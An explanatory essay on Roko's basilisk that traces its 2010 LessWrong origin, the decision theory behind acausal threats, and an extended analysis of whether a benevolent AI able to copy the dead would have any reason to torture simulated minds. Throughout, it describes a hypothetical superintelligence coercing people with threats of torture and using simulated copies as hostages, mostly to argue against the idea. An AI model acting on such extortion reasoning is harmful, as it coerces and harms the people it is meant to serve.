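# Would a benevolent superintelligence that can simulate everyone accurately have any reason to torture simulated minds?

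## What is the question, and where does it come from?

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a benevolent future artificial intelligence (AI) that nevertheless punishes people. A user called Roko posted it on 23 July 2010 to LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and AI that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the year before. Roko suggested that such an AI might punish people who knew how much depended on its creation but did not do all they could to help. In later versions, the AI punishes these people, who may have died long before it existed, by torturing simulated copies of them.

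If an AI can copy a dead person so accurately that hurting the copy counts as punishing that person, it can presumably also copy everyone else who died before it arrived and give them their lives back. In the later versions, the AI punishes people because of those deaths. This raises the question of whether a benevolent superintelligence that can simulate everyone accurately would have any reason left to torture the minds it simulates.

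Some people have found the idea frightening, but most of those who commented on Roko's argument at the time rejected it. Yudkowsky has said there is roughly zero probability that a benevolent AI would torture people for failing to help. His remark appears in a 2021 copy of the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a wiki often critical of LessWrong. For several years that article was the main public account of the affair.

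### Friendly AI and coherent extrapolated volition

Roko wrote for LessWrong readers, who already shared many assumptions. They thought that an AI able to improve its own design might become far more capable than any human, perhaps so quickly that a single system controlled the future. They called the event the singularity and the system a singleton. They believed the future would then depend almost entirely on what the system valued. An AI indifferent to people could destroy them as a side effect of some other project, and readers counted this among the existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

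"Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligent AI that reliably promotes what humans value. The capital F marks this technical sense, so a Friendly AI need not be obliging or pleasant company. The term "unFriendly" covers hostile AIs as well as those that don't care about people or that get human values slightly wrong.

Building a benevolent superintelligence requires some way of telling it what humans value, and nobody can write that down in full. A list written today would also make today's moral mistakes permanent. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, in which the AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown further together. He soon described the proposal as obsolete, but people were still discussing it in 2010 as a plan for Friendly AI. They still disagree about what CEV would contain. The plan was closely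 associated with the Singularity Institute, the research organisation behind LessWrong, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Roko was an intern there when he wrote his post.

### The argument of July 2010

The post had the title *Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick*. The day before, Roko had written about the predicament of people who believed that the Institute's work was the most important in the world. They wanted to give everything they could, and they felt guilty about neglecting their families; some donors' partners had threatened to leave them over the money. The new post added another pressure on the same people. Its central argument goes like this:

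1. A good future depends on somebody building a Friendly AI before a worse AI or some other catastrophe rules it out.
2. A Friendly AI shares human values, so it wants that good future to be as likely as possible.
3. The likelihood rises with the effort and money that people put into reducing existential risk beforehand.
4. People who foresee punishment for holding back will give more than people who foresee none.
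5. The AI may therefore have a punishment policy: a rule, fixed in advance or treated as if it were, that it will harm those who knew and did not help.

Roko considered people at fault if they knew about existential risks and gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. He imagined a future of "fun and plenty" for people who had never thought about these risks, and a "living hell" for a large share of those already working on them, perhaps the least generous half. Giving more out of fear offered no clear escape, because he thought the AI would be even more likely to want to punish someone who reasoned that way. He granted that all this would be unjust, but thought a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, would accept this sort of injustice.

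The "trick" in the title was a way out that relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every physically possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. A donor who bought a lottery ticket and firmly resolved to give away any winnings would win in some branch, and so would keep his side of the bargain for the price of the ticket. When a commenter asked Roko whether he was really doing this, he replied, "Sure". The scheme has played little part in later discussion.

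Others discussed the underlying worry before Roko did. Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong writer, discussed what he called acausal blackmail in March 2010. According to RationalWiki's article, people inside the Singularity Institute were talking about something like the basilisk by July.

### Newcomb's problem and two kinds of decision theory

The fourth and fifth steps are odd because the AI comes into existence after the people it is supposed to influence and has no means of sending them a message. If the threat works, it is because they predict what the AI would do. A threat that involves no message or physical influence between the parties is called an acausal threat. Whether a rational agent would ever make one, or give in to one, depends on a long-running dispute in decision theory, which is usually introduced with a puzzle about two boxes.

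The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a nearly perfect record, which LessWrong writers call Omega, has already forecast the choice. Omega put the $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The player's choice can't change what is in the boxes.

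Causal decision theory, the most popular view among academic decision theorists, holds that an agent should choose the act whose physical effects are best. Its adherents take both boxes, because nothing the player does now can change what Omega did earlier. If the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. If it is not there, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. Either way, taking both leaves the player $1,000 better off. But players who reason like this nearly always go home with $1,000, while those who take only one box nearly always go home with a million. Causal theorists reply that Omega has arranged to reward irrationality, and that a player standing in front of the boxes can no longer do anything about that.

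Policy-based decision theories say that an agent should choose the rule whose adoption has the best results, counting the responses of those who predict the agent's behaviour. They include Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the cryptographer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, and functional decision theory. In the timeless version, according to a definition quoted by the popular science site IFLScience, agents decide as if they were "determining the output of the abstract computation that they implement". Omega's forecast depends on that same computation, so a player whose rule is to take one box will usually find the $1,000,000 inside. If Omega is right with probability *p*, the one-box rule is worth *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and the two-box rule is worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The one-box rule is worth more once *p* passes 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.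 These theories remain unfinished. Yudkowsky deferred the formal statement of the timeless algorithm in his paper on it, and updateless decision theory still lacks a complete formalisation.

The policy-based theories are appealing largely because they let agents who understand each other cooperate. Suppose two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma. Each receives $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $15 and the other nothing. Copies that follow causal decision theory treat each other's moves as independent of their own, so both defect and get $1 each. If they follow a policy-based theory instead, they recognise that they will make the same move, so both cooperate and get $10 each.

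Roko thought that a link strong enough to support cooperation might also support extortion. In a simple example, Alice lives now, and Bob is a program that will run long after she decides whether to leave him a large sum of money. She knows his code exactly, and it makes him do things she likes if she left the money and things she dislikes if she didn't. Her knowledge of the code acts as a threat, so Bob never has to speak to her. If Bob followed causal decision theory, Alice could see from the code that he wouldn't carry out the threat, because doing so couldn't change a decision she had already made. But if Bob chose a general policy rather than judging each act separately, he might count her response as one of the policy's effects. In the basilisk, the future AI is in Bob's position and the Institute's donors are in Alice's, though Yudkowsky has argued that no human knows enough about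 any future AI to be in her position.

### What Roko wanted

People often retell the thought experiment as a demand to pay for AI research now or suffer later. RationalWiki's article compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should live as a believer because the possible rewards and punishments are so large. The article describes it as suggesting that people should support AI development for the same kind of reason.

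Roko was arguing against building the AI his readers had in mind. He thought CEV had a consequence its supporters would hate, namely that an AI faithful to humanity's extrapolated wishes might torment the people who had worked hardest for it. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would sooner bring a mob with pitchforks to the Institute than more donations, Roko answered that he was on the side of the mob. He wanted the Institute to drop CEV in favour of "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers" (x-risk is short for existential risk).

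His aims were not entirely consistent, since the lottery scheme makes sense only for a person who thinks the AI may arrive anyway. Still, if a Friendly AI would have no motive to punish, the threat to donors disappears, and so does Roko's case against CEV. By 2020 Roko himself was comparing the basilisk to Pascal's wager and conceding that both fail because, for any imagined being that punishes one course of action, it is as easy to imagine another that punishes the opposite.

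Yudkowsky deleted the post and its comments within hours, and LessWrong banned discussion of the subject until October 2015. He later called the deletion a huge mistake and said he had never believed Roko's version but had feared that somebody might find a variant that worked. Of the 1,606 people who answered a question about the basilisk in a 2016 survey of LessWrong's readers and former readers, 8.8 per cent said they had felt anxious about it, 11.8 per cent said they had but only because they worried about everything, and 79.4 per cent said they had not. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the figures can't be used to estimate how common the anxiety was among readers in general.

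### Deaths, copies and the accuracy objection

In the post's central passage, the AI's motive is that the threat would lead people to give more to reducing existential risk, which would raise the chances of a good singularity. RationalWiki's article, summarising the post in its own words, emphasises the harm done by delay, since more than 150,000 people die every day, wars go on and millions go hungry, and a Friendly AI could end all of this. At that rate, an AI that arrived ten years late would have failed to prevent about 550 million deaths, and one that arrived an hour late more than 6,000. An AI that counted lives in this way would care a great deal about small amounts of extra help.

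The accounts also differ on how the AI punishes people. Roko's central passage describes a living hell for "current" reducers of existential risk, which reads most naturally as a fate for people who survive to see the singularity, and it doesn't mention copies. In RationalWiki's summary, the AI simulates people, first to predict what they will do and then to punish the simulation for the predicted behavior, in order to influence the original. The original may have died decades or centuries earlier. The journalist Tom Chivers goes further in his book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*. His AI makes a perfect copy of the person's mind and tortures it for billions of subjective years. This threatens the reader rather than a stranger because, Chivers says, a perfect copy would essentially be the same person,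 so making one would amount to bringing that person back to life.

That premise leads to what may be called the accuracy objection, which RationalWiki's article raises in a list of assumptions the basilisk needs. Other assumptions on the list are that a human mind can meaningfully model a superintelligence, that the AI has no better use for its resources than torturing a simulation it made, and that people should care about the torture of a copy as they would about their own. The relevant assumption is that an AI able to make anything that deserved to be called a copy of you would somehow be unable to copy the people it was "too late to save". If it could copy them, their deaths would be "meaningless", according to the article.

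The article doesn't explain this point further, but an example shows the reasoning. Suppose a donor who gave too little died in 2050, and a stranger who had never heard of AI died in the same week. If the AI can make a copy of the donor that really is the donor, living again, then it can restore the dead. A benevolent AI would want to restore the stranger too, along with the rest of the 550 million people who died during a ten-year delay. Their deaths would then be temporary, and the AI would have much less reason to frighten anyone into hurrying. If instead no copy could ever be the original person, the stranger would stay dead, but the AI couldn't punish the donor either. It could only hurt a new mind for something another person failed to do.

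This version of the objection depends on two claims that someone could deny. The first is that punishing a person takes as accurate a copy as saving him does. The second is that deaths were the only loss at stake for the AI. Someone could deny this because Roko's post, unlike its retellings, was about the chance that a good AI would exist at all, and an AI that nobody builds cannot restore anyone.

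## Could a copy be accurate enough to punish but not accurate enough to save?

The accuracy objection works only if punishing the dead and saving them take the same kind of copy. Its steps are these:

1. The AI's motive for punishing people who did not help is that their fear would have brought it about sooner and prevented deaths.
2. Some of those people have died, and the AI can reach them only by copying them.
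3. However accurate a copy is, either it is the dead person, living again, or it is somebody else.
4. If it is the dead person, the AI can also restore everyone who died while the world waited for it, and most of its motive disappears.
5. If it is somebody else, the punishment never reaches the person who failed to help.
6. So the AI either has little motive to punish the dead or has no way to do it.

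A threat can work even if it would harm someone other than the person who receives it. A kidnapper can make a man pay by threatening his daughter. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, torturing a copy doesn't matter to anyone who doesn't regard the copy as himself, so the AI would gain nothing by it. But a donor might give money to spare a copy he regards as a stranger. If copies are new people, the AI couldn't punish the dead by torturing copies, but it could still use the copies as hostages. These hostages would be minds that the AI had created and that had never refused to help anyone.

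The argument also assumes that an AI able to copy the donor can copy everyone else. Whether that is true depends on what "accurate" means, what makes a copy the same person, and how much evidence the dead leave behind.

### Three grades of accuracy

A predictive model may correctly predict what a person would do yet have no feelings. Alexey Turchin's *You Only Live Twice*, an essay on resurrecting the dead by simulation, describes two fairly simple ways to build such a model from a person's records. The AI could take a general model of a human mind, implant memories and adjust it until it behaved like the original. Turchin thinks this would produce only a rough model, something like a very advanced chatbot. Or the AI could read the person's Facebook posts in order and predict the next one, without representing the brain at all.

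A sentient simulation is a simulated mind that can suffer. It need not resemble anyone who ever lived, so an AI could invent a person and hurt her. It's hard to say where calculating a mind stops and creating one begins. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *A simulacrum of revenge*, imagines a djinn that wants a simulated human to suffer and can't tell when the suffering starts. It might start when the djinn finishes the calculation, a step or two earlier, or when the djinn picks the starting state and the rule for changing it, before calculating anything. But in that last case, the djinn could create huge amounts of happiness just by imagining slightly different numbers, which it finds hard to believe. If the boundary is this unclear, an AI that was only trying to predict people might make minds that suffer, which would be a wrong in its own right.

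Restoring a person requires an identity-preserving copy, which is the original person continuing to live. If the AI builds a cheerful man who talks like a widow's late husband, she gets him back only if that man really is her husband.

Torture only requires a mind that can suffer, while punishment also requires that the sufferer be the one who did wrong. If the police can't find a thief and jail his identical twin instead, they haven't punished the thief, even if they first hypnotise the twin into remembering the theft. A rough copy of someone who chose not to donate would be in the twin's position. It might remember reading about the AI and deciding to keep its money, and it might even feel guilty, but the AI would have put those memories there. The copy might be a few minutes old and would never have had any money to give.

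An AI could therefore make a copy that is good enough to torture but not good enough to save or punish. RationalWiki's article makes the related point that a simulation too poor to predict how you would respond to a threat "wouldn't be you". A copy that is you should choose as you would, but a model might predict your choices very well without being you or anyone else.

### Would the copy be the same person?

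In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) asks whether a person could survive a move from brain to computer. He thinks this depends on whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. He thinks a good enough simulation of a brain would probably be conscious, though he stresses that there is no accepted theory of consciousness. If he is wrong and the simulation isn't conscious, it couldn't suffer, so the basilisk would have no victims. The AI also couldn't restore anyone by copying them.

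Even if he is right, consciousness doesn't settle who the copy is. Chalmers imagines a twin who is identical to him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If somebody kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers still dies. Exact similarity is therefore not enough to make the twin Chalmers. Most philosophers think that a later person must also be connected in some way to an earlier one to be the same person, but they disagree about what that connection is.

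On psychological views, a person survives if memories, intentions and other mental states carry on in the right way. LessWrong's usual view is a psychological one, in which a person is a pattern of information that could run on different hardware. RationalWiki's article traces this view to the Extropians mailing list of the 1990s. On biological views, the brain or the living body has to carry on. On closest-continuer views, a person survives as the later being most closely related to him, if the relation is close enough.

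Derek Parfit argued differently in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He considered a brain whose two halves go into different bodies, each keeping much of the original person's mind. The two resulting people can't both be identical to the original, since they aren't identical to each other. But it seems wrong to call the operation an ordinary death, because the original stands in the same close relation to both. Parfit concluded that this relation is what matters, rather than identity.

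Chalmers gives an argument on each side of whether a person survives uploading. Suppose a machine scans a man called Dave without harming him and runs the result on a computer. There are now two conscious beings, the original (BioDave) and the upload (DigiDave). It is natural to think that BioDave is still Dave, with Dave's house and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it's hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave. This suggests that uploading a person and destroying his brain kills him.

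Suppose instead that doctors replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. After 100 months, none of his biological brain remains. No single 1 per cent change seems to have killed him, so Dave has apparently survived as a machine. The doctors could do the same work in a day, or in a minute. If he survives that, it's hard to see why he wouldn't survive an instant replacement. Chalmers leans towards thinking Dave would survive, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate before trying it himself.

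The way a case is described also seems to affect people's judgements about identity. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* describes two cases from a 1970 paper by Bernard Williams. In one, a later person has the earlier person's psychology but not his body, and Williams expected readers to think that the person goes where his mind goes. In the other, the later person has the body but not the psychology, and Williams expected them to think that the person stays with his body. So anyone who feels certain that a tortured copy would be himself should be careful how much weight to give that feeling.

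Professional philosophers haven't settled the matter. PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 survey, reports that 44 per cent supported the psychological view, 19 per cent the biological view, and 15 per cent the view that identity depends on some further fact. Of the 1,016 who answered a question about what happens to someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation, 27 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival and 54 per cent towards death. The survey can't establish who is right, but it shows that the premise behind Chivers's version of the basilisk, that a perfect copy essentially is the person, is a minority opinion among people who study the question.

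A copy of someone long dead raises a further problem, because the AI would have to build it from records instead of scanning a living brain. Chalmers asks whether a reconstructed Einstein would be Einstein waking from a long coma or only a copy of him. He thinks people will probably answer this the same way they answer the question about ordinary uploading. Jacob Cannell proposed this kind of reconstruction in a 2012 LessWrong post, *Resurrection through simulation*. One commenter argued that the copy's history matters, because an upload continues a pattern that came from one particular brain. If the original perishes and some new process happens to produce the same pattern, one needn't accept that the person has continued. The reply was that a computer file carries no tag showing where it came from. In any case, an AI working from records of a person's life would not arrive at that person's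 pattern by coincidence.

The accuracy objection depends on whether the AI could reach the donor but not the stranger under any of these views.

| View | Could a copy punish a dead donor? | Could a copy restore a dead stranger? |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Yes, if it continues his mind closely enough | Yes, if it continues her mind closely enough |
| Biological continuity | No, because his brain and body are gone | No, because her brain and body are gone |
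| Closest continuer | Probably, since no closer continuer exists | Probably, for the same reason |
| Parfit's view | Yes, in the way that matters | Yes, in the way that matters |

Anyone who believes that the AI could torture him after his death should also believe that it could bring back his grandmother, if it knows as much about her as about him. The same holds for people who think that survival comes in degrees. Cannell, for instance, considers a partly accurate copy a partial success and a closer copy better. If a copy with half of a person's memories and character is half a survival, its suffering should worry him about half as much, and a similar copy of his grandmother would half save her. RationalWiki's article also questions whether a copy is still a copy once it has experiences that the original never had. A restored grandmother would have new experiences too, so this doubt applies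 equally to punishing and saving.

The symmetry no longer holds if the donor is mistaken. Suppose that copies are never the original person, and that the AI knows this but the donor doesn't. The threat works, because he gives money out of fear for himself. The AI also still has its motive for making the threat, because the people who died during the delay are dead for good. But since nothing that happened to the copy would happen to the donor, carrying out the threat would mean torturing a newly made innocent to exploit a philosophical error.

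### Could an AI reconstruct the dead?

Chalmers lists what a superintelligence might use to reconstruct a person: brain scans and other medical data, genetic material, audio and video recordings, the person's writings, and other people's memories of them. Human brains share much of their structure, so the records only have to show how this person's brain differed from others. He thinks detailed brain images and extensive video might, in principle, let a superintelligence get close to a working equivalent of the original.

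Turchin proposes a more ambitious project, in which an AI would collect every surviving trace of the past, including letters, photographs, internet archives and DNA from graves and old furniture, and then simulate human history. It would keep correcting the simulation to match what it already knew, such as that Homer composed the *Iliad*. When someone in the simulation died, the AI would store the state of his mind and later wake him in a pleasant afterlife, which might at first resemble the one his religion had taught him to expect. It would skip moments of unbearable pain and fill in only their effects on memory and character. Turchin estimates that the project would need no more than the resources of one solar system.

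This method matters to the accuracy objection because it makes restoration less of a separate task. Simulating one person's whole life means simulating at least parts of the hundreds or thousands of others he dealt with, and Turchin considers this work mostly wasted if the AI keeps only one of them. Simulating everybody together takes less computation per person and makes better use of the evidence, since a single fact can help reconstruct many minds. For example, if a town had a tower, everyone who lived there knew about it. An AI that simulated the twenty-first century to find one person who donated too little would already have done much of the work of finding his neighbours.

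RationalWiki's article is sceptical that any of this could happen. An accurate copy of a dead person would require an enormous amount of data that no longer exists, and nobody could recover it without reversing entropy, the tendency of things to become disordered. When a brain decays, the pattern of its connections turns into tiny differences in the surrounding soil, water and air. Some traces leave the Earth as light, which nothing can overtake. Light that left in 1700 is now more than 300 light years away.

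Cannell answered two objections of this kind. The first was that history is too chaotic to simulate, since people can't forecast even the weather more than a few weeks ahead. He replied that the AI would be reconstructing a past it already knows a good deal about, rather than predicting an unknown future. The second was that the AI would have to know the state of every atom on Earth and every particle of light that had left it. Cannell agreed that reversing all of physics would take an absurd amount of computation, but argued that it was unnecessary because describing one human mind takes far less information than describing a planet.

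The reply about the size of a mind is right, but it doesn't resolve the main difficulty, which is that different people could have left the same surviving records. Suppose the records leave open 20 independent yes-or-no facts about a woman, each equally likely to be true or false. A random guess at all of them will be right about once in a million attempts. A simulation with a few of these facts wrong might still be her, just as people remain themselves after forgetting things, but a real mind contains far more than 20 facts that are never recorded. Turchin accepts that some things about the past will never be known, such as whether Tsar Alexander I joined the plot to kill his father.

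Turchin proposes filling the gaps at random and relying on other universes. In his example, Bob wants to bring back a friend but can't remember whether his surname was Smith or Simpson, so he decides with a quantum coin toss. If his friend was Smith and he brings back Simpson, then in some other universe another Bob, whose friend was Simpson, brings back Smith, and both friends live again somewhere. This works only if there are many universes, which Turchin admits may not be true. It also wouldn't work for punishment, because if the AI needed Smith and its coin came up Simpson, it would be torturing a man from a different universe for something that Smith did.

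Lost information therefore makes the dead harder to save and harder to punish. RationalWiki's article uses this point against the basilisk, because an AI that can't recover the data can't build a copy of the donor. The same point is an equally strong objection to the hope that the AI will bring everyone back.

An AI might also be able to restore people but choose not to. Chalmers doubts that our successors will want to reconstruct every person who ever lived, and Turchin discusses the objection that creating new, happy people would do more good. He replies that people have bonds with particular other people, so someone restored alone would miss her parents, they would miss theirs, and so on back through history. *Righting past wrongs by recovering past lives via simulation* favours a second chance for people whose lives ended early through murder or disease. Even if a benevolent AI found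 these arguments unconvincing, it would be strange for it to spend resources reconstructing the dead only to hurt them, since it was supposed to be punishing people because it cared about deaths.

### When one person leaves more evidence than another

Suppose the AI arrives in 2060 but could have arrived in 2050 with more money. It takes an interest in three people. The first is a LessWrong reader who knew all about it, gave nothing and is still alive. The second is a blogger who also knew and gave nothing, and who died in 2055, leaving thousands of posts, hours of video, medical scans and a DNA sample. The third is a peasant who died in 1700 and left one line in a parish register.

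It seems the AI could punish the blogger without being able to save the peasant. Turchin expects good results for people who died recently, but says that uncertainty grows exponentially as the simulation goes further back. Beyond some point, the AI would have to invent most people's personalities or use the equivalent of a video game's background characters. It might then produce something very close to the blogger, but only a typical farmer of the peasant's time and place.

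The people most at risk from Roko's argument are unusually easy to copy, because they had to know about future AI, which mostly meant reading and writing about it online. RationalWiki's article reports that some LessWrong posters tried to work out how to erase the evidence of themselves so that a future AI couldn't reconstruct them. Some may also have paid for cryonics, the storage of a body or brain at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. Cryonics matters on the biological view, which otherwise rules out both punishment and restoration. Chalmers thinks it is natural to see a revived brain as the same person waking from a coma, though nobody knows whether freezing preserves enough. If it does, the AI could punish or restore a blogger who had been frozen, but not neighbours who had been buried or cremated.

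The peasant's death, however, isn't part of the AI's motive, because he died centuries before anybody could have built it, and no donation in the blogger's lifetime could have saved him. The motive concerns the 550 million or so people who died during the delay, between 2050 and 2060. They were the blogger's contemporaries, and many of them left phone records, photographs, medical files and friends who remembered them. The blogger also died in that decade. If the AI can copy him well enough to punish him, it can undo at least one of the deaths it blames him for.

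Even so, contemporaries don't all leave equal traces. Some of the 550 million will have been very poor or lived far from anyone who kept records, and the AI may be unable to restore them. If it can restore 90 per cent, 55 million people stay dead because of the delay. If it can restore 99 per cent, 5.5 million do. By a simple count of lives, its motive for threatening the blogger has fallen to a tenth or a hundredth of what it was. But an AI that cares about every death would still care about 5.5 million, so unequal evidence does leave part of the basilisk's motive in place.

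This argument works only if the AI is less powerful than the question assumes. An AI that can simulate everyone accurately can simulate both the blogger and his neighbours, even if the neighbours left almost no records. If an accurate simulation of the blogger is the blogger, the same is true of everyone else, and the AI can save them all.

### People who need no copying

A reader who is still alive in 2060 is a harder case for the objection, because an AI that couldn't copy anyone could still find him and hurt him. This case is also closer to Roko's central passage, which doesn't mention copies.

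The accuracy objection helps the reader only if copies preserve people. If they do, and the AI can make them, it can restore those who died between 2050 and 2060, so their deaths give it little reason to have wanted him frightened, whether it would punish him in his own body or in a computer. The objection then works for him just as it does for the blogger.

If copies don't preserve people, the blogger is safe, because the AI can only make somebody who resembles him. But it could still punish the reader, whom it blames and who is still there. It would also keep its original motive, because the 550 million are permanently dead. Most of the philosophers who answered the survey question about uploading leaned towards the view that copies don't preserve people.

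A threat limited to the living is weaker than the one in most retellings. People who expect to die before the AI arrives can ignore it, and a donor who is unsure when the AI will arrive has to discount the threat by the chance that he'll be dead by then. But for people who expect to be alive, the accuracy objection rules out the threat only if copies can bring back the dead. If they can't, the case against the threat has to rest on what the AI would gain by carrying it out and on whether a benevolent agent would do so.

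## If the dead can be restored, what would still be lost by building the AI late or never?

Suppose that copies preserve people and that the AI can restore everyone who has died. It arrives in 2060, but it could have arrived in 2050 if people had given more. During those ten years, people died, people suffered, and the stars gave off energy that could have supported new lives. There was also a chance that a catastrophe would stop anyone from ever building the AI. Any of these might make a benevolent AI wish that it had frightened people into helping, but restoring the dead makes up for some of them much better than for others.

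### Deaths during the delay

RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* puts deaths at 150,000 a day, or about 548 million over a ten-year delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts them at 170,000 a day, or 621 million over the same period. He also estimates that people would live about another 1,400 years on average if medicine could keep their risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If death is permanent and a superintelligence could provide such medicine, a ten-year delay would deprive the 548 million people of about 767 billion years of life in total.

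If the AI can restore the dead, the loss is far smaller. Deaths spread evenly over the decade would leave each person dead for five years on average, or 2.7 billion years in all. That is less than half of one per cent of the 767 billion years lost if the dead can't be restored. Even this overstates the loss, because a woman who dies in 2055 and is restored in 2060 still has 1,400 years ahead of her, though they begin ten years later than they could have. She has missed five years of her children's lives, as she might in a long coma.

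Restoration would mean that many more people were waiting for the AI, but this wouldn't in itself make delay worse, because the dead don't experience the wait. RationalWiki's article suggests that perhaps 100 billion humans have existed since 50,000 BC. If the AI could restore nearly all of them, a ten-year delay would add up to about a trillion years of waiting, which is more than the 767 billion. Yet a man who died in 1700 would notice no difference between waking in 2050 and 2060. He would lose life only if the time or energy available to everybody were limited, so that starting late meant having less.

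Even so, RationalWiki's article goes too far in saying that these deaths are meaningless if the AI can copy the dead. Many of the dying are afraid or in pain. A mother whose son dies in 2051 may not know that he is coming back, and she may grieve for nine years until he returns. His return ends her grief, but she has still lived through those nine years.

### Suffering that has already happened

The AI could restore a woman who burned to death, heal her, and give her thousands of happy years. It could also remove her memory of the fire if she wanted, but it couldn't change what she felt in it.

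Even if every victim later returns to life, the AI has a reason to have wanted people to build it sooner, because it could have prevented some of their suffering. If it arrived in 2060 instead of 2050, for example, people lived through a decade of wars and hunger that it might have ended. Earlier suffering, such as the Black Death, gives it no such reason, because no donor living in 2045 could have prevented that by giving more to AI research.

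In *Back to the Future*, Turchin proposes a way for a future AI to help people who suffered before it existed. He had once heard screams at night from a burning building where a young girl died behind barred windows, and he wanted to know whether anyone could ever do something about pain like hers. He also had in mind people a malevolent AI might torture in another universe.

Turchin's proposal relies on people being unsure which of several copies they are. Suppose someone makes 100 copies of a man and shuts each in a box. The boxes look the same from inside, but 99 are red outside and one is green. Turchin adopts the self-sampling assumption, which says that each copy should reason as if he were a random member of the group. Each should therefore be 99 per cent confident that his box is red.

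Turchin applies this reasoning to the next moment of a person's life. Suppose a patient is in agony at midnight, and in the far future an AI creates 1,000 minds that remember that moment and find, a second later, that the pain is fading. If remembering the last moment is all it takes to be the same person in the next one, she has 1,001 next moments, and 1,000 of them bring relief, so she should be 99.9 per cent confident that the pain is about to fade. The AI gives each of the 1,000 a life that gets steadily happier, merging some of them to save computing power. It then does the same for the patient's next second of pain, and the one after that. Turchin says even one copy each second would be enough, since after ten seconds she would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of still being in her original bed.

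The AI wouldn't know exactly what everyone in the past had felt, so Turchin again relies on chance and on other universes. Benevolent AIs in different universes, unable to communicate, would share the work of generating minds at random until every possible sufferer had a rescuer. The scheme works only if every possible universe exists and identity depends on memory alone, not on a continuous brain or stream of consciousness. Turchin suggests that sufferers unsure about the philosophy might still give it a 10 to 50 per cent chance of working, but he doesn't derive those numbers.

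Turchin argues that curing past suffering and resurrecting the dead are technically the same procedure, because both give a person a next moment that she did not get in her original circumstances. If he is right, an AI that could do one could do the other, and the accuracy objection applies to suffering as well as death. The AI would have no more reason to regret the pain of the 2050s than the deaths.

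But the AI has added 1,000 good continuations without removing the bad one, because the original patient is still in her bed. At one minute past midnight, the 1,000 new minds feel better, but she feels exactly as she would have if nobody had created them. If she survives and writes in her diary the next morning that it was the worst night of her life, then somebody lived through every second of that night.

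Readers made this objection to *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, an earlier version of the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum. (S-risks are risks of suffering on a vast scale.) One of them wrote that "The person who experienced suffering still experienced suffering." Turchin conceded that a Friendly AI couldn't reduce the number of suffering moments, but said that it could offer an immediate way out of each one, and that this would matter to the person in pain even if it didn't change a utilitarian's total. But the way out changes only what she should expect to feel next. If the self-sampling assumption is correct, she has good reason to hope, though she may not have even that comfort if she has never heard of the scheme.

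Turchin also argued that the scheme would increase total happiness, because relief from agony would be an extremely happy experience. A reader replied that the AI could instead create new people with happy lives. If the relief of being rescued made for the best life, the AI could produce it in somebody who only believed he had been rescued and had no link to anyone in history. That link may matter a great deal to an AI that cares about particular people, since it would want good things to happen to the woman who burned and not just to someone. It would then have a reason to restore her and make her happy, whether or not relief from agony adds to total happiness.

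The scheme also has dangers. In the forum version, the AI copied the moment of agony 1,000 times before easing it, and Turchin acknowledged that this would multiply the suffering in the universe by 1,000. He later changed the plan so that the copies begin one moment later, when the pain has eased. He still warns in the paper that a mistake could cause the kind of suffering the scheme is meant to cure, and that the project might use up almost all the resources of the observable universe.

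Even on assumptions that favour Turchin, then, he has described a way to compensate people who suffered. Restoration already does much of that, because it gives them a chance of a long and happy life. The AI therefore still has some reason to hurry, since it would rather be built in 2050 and prevent ten years of pain than be built in 2060 and compensate people for it.

### Lives that never began

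A delay may also be a loss for people who never exist because of it. Bostrom (2003) points out in *Astronomical Waste* that stars are heating and lighting "empty rooms", using up energy that can't be recovered. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people whose lives were worth living, but less of it is left for each year that the civilisation arrives late.

Bostrom estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the region of space that contains our galaxy and about ten trillion (10¹³) stars. With advanced technology, the energy of each star might power a computer that performed 10⁴² operations a second. Simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ operations a second, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people at once, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸, a 1 followed by 38 zeros. Counting a life as roughly a century, he concludes that about 10³⁸ potential lives are lost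 with each century of delay, or about 10²⁹ every second.

Some people doubt that a simulation could be conscious, so he also makes an estimate for biological humans. If ten billion of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³. More than ten trillion potential lives would then be lost with each second of delay.

On these figures, a ten-year delay prevents between 10²² and 10³⁷ lives. The lower number is about 18 trillion times the 548 million deaths, so for an AI that counted possible lives equally with actual ones, restoring the dead would make up for almost none of the loss from arriving late. People who never existed left no records or brains to copy. The AI can create other people from 2060 onwards, but without the delay it could have created them as well as the people supported by the energy of the 2050s.

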